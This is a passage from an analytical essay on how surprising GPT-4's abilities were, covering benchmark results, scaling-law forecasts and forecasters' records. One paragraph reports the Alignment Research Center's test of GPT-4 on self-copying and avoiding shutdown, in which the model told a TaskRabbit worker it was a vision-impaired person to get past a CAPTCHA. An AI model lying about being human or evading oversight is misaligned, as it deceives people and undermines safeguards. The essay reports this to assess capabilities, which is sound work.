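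Other researchers have found a similar mix. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people, and GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at detecting faux pas, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it failed to draw one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) warns that GPT-4 was probably trained on many of the classic tasks, which is why Kosinski's hand-written stories are better evidence. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) want researchers to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations, as they do with animals. Such an explanation, if correct, would make the ability less impressive in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it would not show that the ability was new in GPT-4.

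### Hindsight Neglect

Larger models usually do better, but on a few tasks they do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, and 11 of the 99 entries won cash prizes. One winner, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was a good decision. In one question, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the model is asked whether he made the right decision.

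expected value = 0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

The answer is no because the bet was terrible, even though David won. The prompt begins with ten correctly solved examples, but in all of them good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model can get every example right by checking whether the person won. Small models guess, while somewhat larger ones pick up this misleading pattern and do worse than guessing.

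OpenAI gave this task as an example of an ability that is hard to predict, because its smaller models did worse as size increased and GPT-4 reversed the trend. But Google had already seen the reversal in PaLM. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of PaLM on the contest's tasks. The right-hand column shows the scores when the prompt also included a worked example with the reasoning written out.

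| PaLM parameters | Original prompt | With written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 97.1% |

(These figures are from a later revision, which corrected a mix-up between two tasks in the results for the 62-billion-parameter model.)

OpenAI's technical report cites this result. So GPT-4's success on Hindsight Neglect was not new in kind, and the largest PaLM needed no more help than GPT-4 did. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such tasks contain an easier distractor task, here noticing who won, which medium-sized models can do and large ones can ignore.

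Another prize-winning task, Into the Unknown, is better evidence of a new ability. The model reads a short story and a question, such as why Aaron cancelled his trip to Paris, then chooses which of two new facts would help answer it. One fact repeats something already in the story (Aaron likes croissants), and the other is useful (Aaron was offered an internship). McKenzie and colleagues report that every model they examined ended up below chance except GPT-4, which did well. The largest PaLM scored 36.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

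With one worked example that included the reasoning, however, PaLM scored 83.4%, so it already had the ability, even though the ordinary prompt did not bring it out. GPT-4 could do the task without such an example. McKenzie and colleagues got the GPT-4 results for this task by private correspondence and know little about the version that produced them. GPT-4 did badly on Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a different ending, so larger models could still do worse than smaller ones on some tasks.

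### Other languages

GPT-4's high MMLU scores in Welsh, Swahili and other languages may not reflect a new ability. OpenAI compared them with the English scores of PaLM, Chinchilla and GPT-3.5. It did not publish the earlier models' scores in Welsh or Swahili, so we can't tell from the comparison whether those models scored above chance. They may well have, since GPT-3 could already translate between languages in 2020.

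OpenAI translated the questions with Microsoft's Azure Translate, which sometimes lost details that a question depended on. It also sometimes left names in English, which may have helped the model. The prompts had three solved examples instead of the usual five, because text in some languages takes up many more tokens.

GPT-4's improvement in languages such as Latvian and Welsh was probably new only in degree, though it may have mattered a good deal to users. About two million people speak Latvian and 600,000 speak Welsh. A model that answers exam questions in those languages better than the best earlier models did in English is useful to people whom developers had mostly ignored. This is one of the clearer cases where an improvement could have made a new use possible.

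### Acting through tools

WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct had already connected language models to browsers, robots and simulated shops. OpenAI's testers also connected GPT-4 to outside tools before its release, mostly to look for dangers.

In one test, an outside expert connected an early version of GPT-4 to search tools for scientific papers and chemicals, and asked it to find a purchasable substitute for a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 found one. The prompt described each tool and set out the loop that ReAct uses, in which the model cycles through a thought, an action and the result. The prompt included no worked examples, although ReAct's had needed one to six. When GPT-4 gave a tool a compound's name instead of the chemical code it required, the tool returned an error, and GPT-4 looked up the code and carried on.

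The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, tested whether GPT-4 could do worrying things on its own, such as make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The researchers put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They found it ineffective at these tasks. In a well-known episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was a person with impaired vision. The episode shows that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie in context, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would set out to deceive someone, because the system card does not specify how much the researchers had guided it up to that point.

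The overall finding that GPT-4 was ineffective is also limited, because the center could not fine-tune the model for the tasks and did not have the final version, which OpenAI says was better in some relevant ways.

PaLM could already act through tools, so GPT-4's ability to do so was new only in degree. GPT-4 seems to have needed less help, but its system card includes no success rates to compare with the 71% PaLM achieved on simulated household tasks using ReAct prompting.

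### One model for everything

Going ability by ability may miss what was most unusual about GPT-4. One of OpenAI's examples is an exam question from the École Polytechnique, a French engineering school. The prompt is a picture of the exam page, in French, with a diagram of a radiation detector attached to a metal bar. The question asks for the temperature at every point along the bar. GPT-4 set the second derivative of the temperature to zero, used the temperatures at the two ends, and got the right formula:

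T(x) = T₀ + (T_b − T₀) × x/L

To do this, a system has to read a picture, understand French, know some physics and solve a simple differential equation. In 2022, those abilities were spread across systems with different requirements.

| Ability | Earlier system | Help it needed | Open to outsiders before GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about images | Flamingo | Up to 32 solved examples | No |
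| Explaining written jokes | PaLM | Two solved examples | No |
| Competition mathematics | Minerva | Further training, four examples, 64 attempts | No |
| Grade-school word problems | Codex (2022 version), PaLM | Eight worked examples | Codex only |
| Following plain instructions | InstructGPT, ChatGPT | None | Yes |
| Acting through text commands | PaLM or GPT-3 with ReAct | One to six worked examples | GPT-3 only |

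GPT-4 could do something in every row, usually from a plain request. On this view, it doesn't matter that each ability had a precedent, because no single earlier system had them all. GPT-4's greater reliability strengthens the case. The arithmetic of the false-belief tasks applies to any job with many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 16-step job about one time in five, while a system that gets 98% right finishes it nearly three times in four. Someone who needs the job done might reasonably say that only the second system can do it.

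One could reply that PaLM had come close to this a year earlier. The same network could explain jokes, solve word problems, write code, take actions through ReAct prompting and solve the Hindsight Neglect task. It could not take images as input and had not been trained to follow plain instructions. Flamingo had shown how to add image input to an existing language model, and InstructGPT had shown how to train a model to follow instructions. At the end of 2022, an informed reader could have expected somebody to combine the three, and had no reason to think it would take long.

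OpenAI says that GPT-4 invents facts, makes simple reasoning errors and can be confidently wrong. Before GPT-4 was trained on human feedback, its confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right. That training made the match much worse, so users could not rely on low confidence to warn them of errors. A specialist was also still much better than GPT-4 at contest programming.

None of GPT-4's abilities was clearly new in kind, with the possible exception of explaining visual jokes, for which the evidence is thin. This doesn't rule out that GPT-4 made new uses possible. People who said in March 2023 that they had never seen anything like it and people who said that it was all in the 2022 papers could both be right.

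### What people could try for themselves

Most people could not check the 2022 papers, so GPT-4 also gave them evidence about Google's claims. To see how much, suppose a sceptical reader in 2022 thought there was a 40% chance that PaLM could explain jokes as well as Google's examples suggested. Suppose the reader also thought that, if so, another company's model would be able to do it within a year with 90% probability, and otherwise with 30% probability. After seeing GPT-4 explain jokes, the reader should put the chance that Google's claim was sound at:

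(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 67%

Such a person was reasonable to change their mind about how capable AI was. But if PaLM really had been that good, less had changed in the eleven months between PaLM and GPT-4 than they would otherwise have thought. The evidence should raise their estimate of how capable AI was more than their estimate of how fast it was improving that winter.

This argument is strongest for jokes and competition mathematics, where outsiders couldn't use the best earlier systems. It is weaker for word problems, programming and following instructions, because outsiders could already use Codex, GPT-3 or ChatGPT for those. Tests of reasoning about false beliefs show how much access can matter. Ullman could test Kosinski's claims within weeks because anyone could run GPT-3.5, and by changing the stories he found failures that the original results had not shown. Nobody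 outside Google could test PaLM's explanation of the zebra and umbrella joke in the same way.

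## What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4 from small training runs

OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models by the same methods as GPT-4 and used them to forecast GPT-4's loss and how often its programs would pass the HumanEval tests. Both forecasts were close. Before March 2023, outsiders had to guess at the next model from older ones and from other companies' papers. Whether OpenAI's forecasts made GPT-4 unsurprising depends on how well a model's loss predicts its abilities.

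### The loss forecast

OpenAI fitted this scaling law to the losses of the small models:

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c

C is a model's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and L(C) is the model's loss. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute would remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure whether a programmer will call a variable "count" or "total". The rest of the loss, a × Cᵇ, shrinks as compute grows because b is negative. For GPT-4, C is 1, so its predicted loss is a + c.

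OpenAI did not publish its values for a, b and c, but invented numbers show how the method works.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 2.6 | – |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1/100 (forecast) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 (forecast) | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Each model has 100 times the compute of the one above it, and each drop in loss is half the previous one. Continuing the pattern gives a loss of 1.1 for the full-size model, which corresponds to a = 0.1, b ≈ −0.15 and c = 1.0. A forecaster who left out c and fitted a curve through the second and third models would predict 0.85. A small measurement error also changes the forecast, which would be about 1.15 if the third model's loss were 1.42 instead of 1.40.

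OpenAI based its forecast on models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from that run.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It chose this code because there was a lot of it and it was easy to use. The code was private, so it could not have entered the training data from the web. In 2025, OpenAI researchers discussing GPT-4.5 still called the company's codebase their best unseen test, according to a transcript quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model.

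OpenAI says the fit predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy", but it published the result only as a graph. A LessWrong post, *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT*, estimates from the graph that GPT-4's loss was about 1.2 bits per word. (The post converts this to 1.73 in natural-log units, but the correct figure is 0.83.) A loss of 1.2 bits means the probability GPT-4 gave the correct next word had a geometric mean of about 44%.

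### What the forecast was for

Training depends on many settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters. Researchers can try hundreds of combinations on a small model, but not on one as expensive as GPT-4. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for wanting rules that carry settings from small models to large ones. OpenAI therefore needed its small runs to predict GPT-4's results reliably. If GPT-4's loss had ended up well above the predicted curve, the cause would probably have been a fault in the settings or the software.

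OpenAI says in its release announcement, *GPT-4*, that it spent two years rebuilding its training software and trained GPT-3.5 as a first test run, which exposed some bugs. GPT-4 was the company's first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance.

Predicting from small runs was harder than the simple formula suggests. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and DeepMind's 2022 study disagreed about how much a model's training data should grow with its size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many different settings. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that extrapolating loss compounds small errors.

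GPT-4's loss matched the predicted curve partly because OpenAI had worked hard to make its training predictable. An outsider who knew the published scaling laws in 2022 could not be sure that a company would succeed at this.

### The HumanEval forecast

OpenAI's second forecast was about programming. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's programs that pass its tests. OpenAI used this formula for groups of HumanEval problems:

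−(average of ln(pass rate) over the problems) = α × C^(−k)

α and k are positive constants, and this k is unrelated to the k in pass@k. Suppose α is 0.5 and k is 0.1.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | α × C^(−k) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 1/10,000 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.50 | 61% |

The typical pass rate is e to the power of minus the value in the middle column. It is a geometric mean, which gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The typical pass rate was therefore not a forecast of the 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on HumanEval.

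The smaller models in this fit were trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began.

The formula fails if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once when given many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

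OpenAI does not explain that miss. One possible reason is that the formula has no counterpart to c, so its predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. If a few of the easy problems had unclear instructions or faulty tests, the real limit would be lower.

OpenAI suspects that the same formula holds for the 15 hardest problems, but low pass rates are difficult to measure. If one program in 10,000 works, researchers need about 10,000 attempts to see one success. These are also the problems where GPT-4 might have been able to do something smaller models couldn't. The method works where smaller models already succeed occasionally, so it is better at predicting how much an existing ability will improve than at predicting new abilities.

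### Why a small change in loss can matter a lot

The arithmetic of the false-belief tasks also applies within a single answer. If all 10 tokens of an answer must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability q:

chance of a correct answer = q¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

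Raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. Someone who tested only whole answers would see almost no correct ones for a long time and then a rapid rise.

The overall loss would barely change. If q is also the probability that the model gives to the right token, the loss on these tokens falls from 0.22 to 0.05. If one token in 10,000 belongs to such an answer, the average loss falls by less than 0.00002. A model could get the same reduction by becoming slightly better at predicting recipes. OpenAI therefore could not tell from the loss forecast whether GPT-4 would be able to do any particular sum.

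The assumption that errors are independent is crude. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that token errors are correlated and that a small share of tokens decides whether an answer is right. It cites a study in which the loss on about 9% of tokens tracked success at tasks very closely, while the loss on the other 91% was almost unrelated to it. If this is right, the average loss mostly reflects tokens that don't affect the answer.

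### Ganguli and colleagues: predictable on average, unpredictable in detail

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models in general have a highly predictable loss, but that nobody can predict their specific abilities. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, and scores across many tasks tend to improve with it. Any one task is a tiny part of what the model has learned to predict, so its ability at that task can change quickly even when the average changes smoothly. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

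They give three examples of sudden improvement:

- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.
- DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion.
- In a series of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

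The third example is the least dramatic because both scores are low. The first two, like GPT-3's other jumps, are hard to judge because the models compared differ so much in size.

The other half of their argument is that developers may not know what a language model can do until someone tries the right prompt, because people can type anything into it. This holds whatever the shape of these curves. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Step-by-step prompting is a stronger case, since GPT-3 had been available for about two years before Kojima and colleagues published their one-sentence prompt. A perfect forecast of GPT-3's loss in 2020 would not have revealed the prompt's effect.

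### Whether the jumps are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes an argument similar to Ganguli and colleagues' about emergent abilities, which small models lack and large ones have.

Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford and his co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines their argument that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, can turn smooth progress on individual tokens into a sharp jump, as in the table above. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for each correct token, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size.

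*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that partial credit is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried a different partial-credit measure on a word-unscrambling task and concluded that, even with an exact forecast of that measure, converting it into the share of correct answers would be too noisy to be useful.

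I find Schaeffer's argument a convincing account of how many abilities develop, but it helps a forecaster only if somebody has measured the partial progress beforehand and knows how it translates into correct answers. In 2022 nobody had published that relationship for most of the things GPT-4 could do.

### Models with the same loss have similar abilities

Loss still predicts test scores much better than model size does. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, then gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less.

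On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, the models stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability the model gave to the right option instead of counting right answers. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier, though Du and colleagues say this doesn't always mean progress on the task.

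*LLMs on the Line* (2025) extends the result to different network designs. If two models have a similar loss on the same training data, they also have similar losses on many other tasks. Only the choice of training data made much difference.

Someone could have used this to infer GPT-4's abilities from its predicted loss only if another model had already reached that loss on the same data, and none of the small models in OpenAI's fit had. In Du's experiment, a forecaster who had only the models with losses above 2.2 would have seen no progress on GSM8K and had no reason to expect any.

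The match between loss and test performance is also weak when models differ in their training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their ranking on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

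They did better by running each model on expert solutions and measuring, for example, how often its most probable next token matched the expert's. A combination of such measures had a correlation of 0.81 on tests they had not used to choose it. This works because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right step.

### Forecasting test scores

Since 2023 other researchers have tried to do for many tests what OpenAI did for HumanEval, with mixed results.

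*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined model scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Some of this irregularity may come from how the experiments were set up. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models had very similar losses, but showed a clear trend in another study with a wider range of losses.

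The text used to measure the loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection of web pages looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. When they measured loss on program code, the order reversed. OpenAI's published forecast was for loss on code, so it may be a poor guide to how GPT-4 would handle conversation.

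Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out the loss. They forecast scores directly from compute with almost the same formula that OpenAI had used for HumanEval:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the score for guessing. They fitted the formula to small models at Apple and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute on 12 tests. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K. This method also needs smaller models that score at least five points above chance, because they ignored lower scores as too noisy.

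With hindsight, the same formula fits Ganguli and colleagues' first example fairly well. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so their compute was roughly proportional to their size. If the score on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion, the formula predicts 72% at 175 billion, and the real score was 80%. But the curve is fitted to only two points, and the prediction rises to 92% if the smaller model scored 0.1% instead of 1%. Someone with this formula in 2020 could have expected a large jump but not known its size.

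Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a formula like OpenAI's on Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted how often the largest model would solve GSM8K problems using only models trained with less compute. For one or 100 attempts per problem, the predictions were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the largest model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the threshold was about 1/30. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's HumanEval score from models with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

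The curve for a single attempt at GSM8K also levels off at about 14%, however much compute the model gets. GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because GPT-4 had different training data and solved examples in its prompt, but it shows how inaccurate a formula can be far outside the range of models it was fitted to.

The table compares how far each team extrapolated.

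| Forecast | What it predicted | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | Loss on its own code | At least 10,000-fold | Accurate, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | Pass rates in six groups of problems | At least 1,000-fold | Close, except on the easiest group |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass rates on GSM8K | Up to about 100-fold | Reliable only within this range |
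| Patel and colleagues | Scores later in a training run | Up to 18-fold | About half the error of other methods |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 tests | Up to 6.7-fold | Average error of 2 points |

OpenAI's HumanEval forecast extrapolated much further than the later ones. This may be because OpenAI's models were better matched to each other, or because OpenAI chose a favourable test and left out the problems hardest to predict.

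According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), predicting a model's scores remains a challenge even with carefully chosen measures. Because small models score near chance on GSM8K and HumanEval, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) instead measures how well each model predicts the text of the correct answer. Models of different sizes then fall on a single curve when plotted against their overall loss. The curve predicts the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which still has to be converted into a pass rate.

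Loss has also become less informative about new models. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4.5* says that the company can predict the loss and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was the next point on the same scaling trend. But GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Since about September 2024, developers have put more compute into training models to reason after they learn to predict text, and a forecast of the loss does not cover that stage.

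### What the forecasts imply about surprise

OpenAI's staff were in the best position to predict what GPT-4 could do, because they knew how much compute it would get and had curves predicting its loss and its pass rates on most HumanEval problems. Even so, they found some abilities hard to predict, such as performance on the Hindsight Neglect task. They said they planned to record predictions for various abilities before training future large models, which suggests they had done little of this for GPT-4. The technical report describes two successful forecasts and doesn't mention whether OpenAI tried others.

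OpenAI published both forecasts only when it released GPT-4, so people outside the company could not use them beforehand. They could have forecast GPT-4's loss themselves from published scaling laws, but only by guessing its compute, which OpenAI still withheld after the release. They would then have had to work out what a model with that loss could do.

OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss is a weak reason to say that people should not have been surprised by its abilities. The prediction did not cover what a model with that loss could do, so someone who became more worried in 2023 after seeing GPT-4's abilities had learned something new. The prediction is a better reply to someone who thinks that GPT-4's training must have involved a sudden breakthrough, because the loss was about what OpenAI had extrapolated from smaller models.

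## What outside forecasters expected before GPT-4

Nobody outside OpenAI could fit curves to the smaller models related to GPT-4. But between 2020 and early 2023, several people published forecasts of the scores language models would reach by specific dates, so we can check how wrong each forecast was and when the error showed. The largest error became clear in June 2022, eight and a half months before GPT-4's release.

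### The 2021 contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on MATH and MMLU, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each test by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU by June 2022, and thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Minerva reached 50% on MATH, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 68% on MMLU.

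Steinhardt also underestimated progress on MATH. He had found the forecasters' prediction of 52% by 2025 surprisingly high, and wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Minerva reached 50% three years early. On the contest's two computer vision tests, the forecasters were off by only two to four points, with one forecast too high and one too low, so the surprise was about language models rather than AI in general.

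Google announced Minerva on the last day that counted for the forecast. Had it done so a day later, the published record on MATH would still have been GPT-2's 6.9%, and the forecasters' 13% would have looked too optimistic. They would then have missed badly in 2023, when they expected 21%. A single paper raised the record by 43 points, so forecasting the record on a particular date partly meant guessing when someone would publish.

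The MATH paper had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that progress would need better methods if this continued. PaLM's low scores showed that this was mostly right. Forecasters were wrong about how soon the better methods would arrive, and Minerva's turned out to be fairly simple. People may also have overestimated how hard the test was. One reader who downloaded MATH commented that many of the problems needed only routine calculation, and that time pressure may explain the students' lower scores.

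Hypermind's forecasters had some excuses, since its software limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions and the prizes came to roughly $80 per person for each test. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and let it enter any distribution it liked. Minerva's 50.3%, reached four years before the forecast date, was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast.

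Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. Forecasters in 2021 therefore had no obvious reason to predict faster progress.

### The forecasts of July 2022

After the first results, Steinhardt challenged other researchers to register predictions for the following year, and made his own. He and his research group spent an hour on the exercise, and he wrote up the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. For MATH they approached the question in several ways:

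- **Possible improvements.** Minerva often found a sound solution in one of its attempts but lost the vote, so a better way of choosing among attempts could add a lot. More training data, better prompts and a better-trained base model could each add a few points. Together these suggested a gain of about 21 points, to 71%.
- **The past rate.** The record had risen by nearly three points a month. Continuing at that rate would give 85%, but progress on a new test usually slows after the first big jump. At 60% of the old rate, the result was again 71%.
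- **The chance of no progress.** Laboratories had published six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically on mathematics, at about 1.1 a year, it is e^(−1.1), or 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other, and a new model's makers might not test it on MATH. Steinhardt settled on 12%.

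His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

For MMLU he noticed that the record understated what existing methods could do. Chinchilla held it with 67.5%, but Minerva was 20 points better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up about a third of the test. A model as good as Chinchilla on the rest and as good as Minerva on those would already score:

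67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 1/3 ≈ 74.2%

Nobody had trained such a model. Allowing for normal progress as well, he put his median forecast at 82%, with a 25% chance of a result above 89%.

By 30 June 2023 the scores were 69.6% on MATH, from OpenAI's specially trained GPT-4 with majority voting, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself. Planned Obsolescence reports that the MATH result fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and that the MMLU result fell at his 66th. Steinhardt did not count OpenAI's higher MATH score of 78.2% because the model's training broke the contest's rules. Even that score would have landed at about his 64th percentile.

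Two results are too few to show that someone is a good forecaster, and the ranges were wide. But someone who read the Minerva paper carefully in July 2022 could have expected an MMLU score close to GPT-4's within a year. Hypermind's forecasters had access to the same papers, but their median forecast for MMLU that summer was 72.5%. That was lower than the 74.2% Steinhardt had got by combining two existing models, and 14 points below GPT-4's score.

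These forecasters were partly predicting a model that already existed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to a LessWrong post about its release, and spent the following months adjusting and testing it.

Forecasters have had a mixed record since. In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for the best MATH score by mid-2025 was 88%. The best score was already 94.8% when Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed at the start of 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, almost exactly the actual 40.7%. The median was seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

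### Extending the curves

Lukas Finnveden had tried a more systematic method in 2020, soon after GPT-3. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* he took the test scores of OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models and asked what a much larger model would score. He first put all the tests on one scale:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a four-option test with a realistic maximum of 95%, a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%.

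He plotted the scores against loss rather than model size, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is far more than a small model needs, so plotting against size would have made the small models look too good and the trend too flat. He then used OpenAI's 2020 scaling law to work out the model size, data and compute needed to reach a given loss. This method assumes that models with equal loss have about equal abilities, whatever their size. Later experiments broadly supported that assumption for models trained on the same data.

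Finnveden extended each trend both as a straight line and as an S-curve, which flattens as it approaches the maximum. Suppose a model has a normalised score of 50%, and the trend is rising by 17.5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. After three such increases, the straight line would pass 100%, while the S-curve would stay below it.

| Increase in compute | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
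| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 67.5% | 67% |
| 100-fold | 85% | 80% |
| 1,000-fold | 102.5% | 89% |

The straight line eventually gives impossible scores, but it barely differs from the S-curves over the first hundredfold increase. Finnveden thought the S-curves were the better guess and would probably underestimate scores.

He found that GPT-3 performed about as well as the results from smaller models suggested it would. OpenAI's own graph of average scores curved upwards at the end, largely because ten of the tests were arithmetic, which improved suddenly. When he gave each of 11 categories equal weight, most of the curve disappeared. He estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in compute, at a cost of around $1 billion at 2020 prices, and said a hundredfold increase was unlikely to be enough.

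In April 2022 he added PaLM to the graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*. Its average performance was on the trend, with some categories above it and others below. He found this slightly disappointing, because two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a trend drawn from 2020 models. He also warned that the weighting of categories was arbitrary.

In May 2023, Finnveden compared GPT-4 with his trend curves on four of the more than 20 tests in his set, the only ones for which OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores. He fitted the curves to GPT-3 and PaLM alone, then predicted GPT-4's scores using Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, about 60 times GPT-3's. GPT-4 beat the trend on a test of grade-school science questions, matched it on a test of everyday common sense, and fell short on WinoGrande and DROP. On average it was on trend, or perhaps slightly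 below, given that OpenAI had better methods by then.

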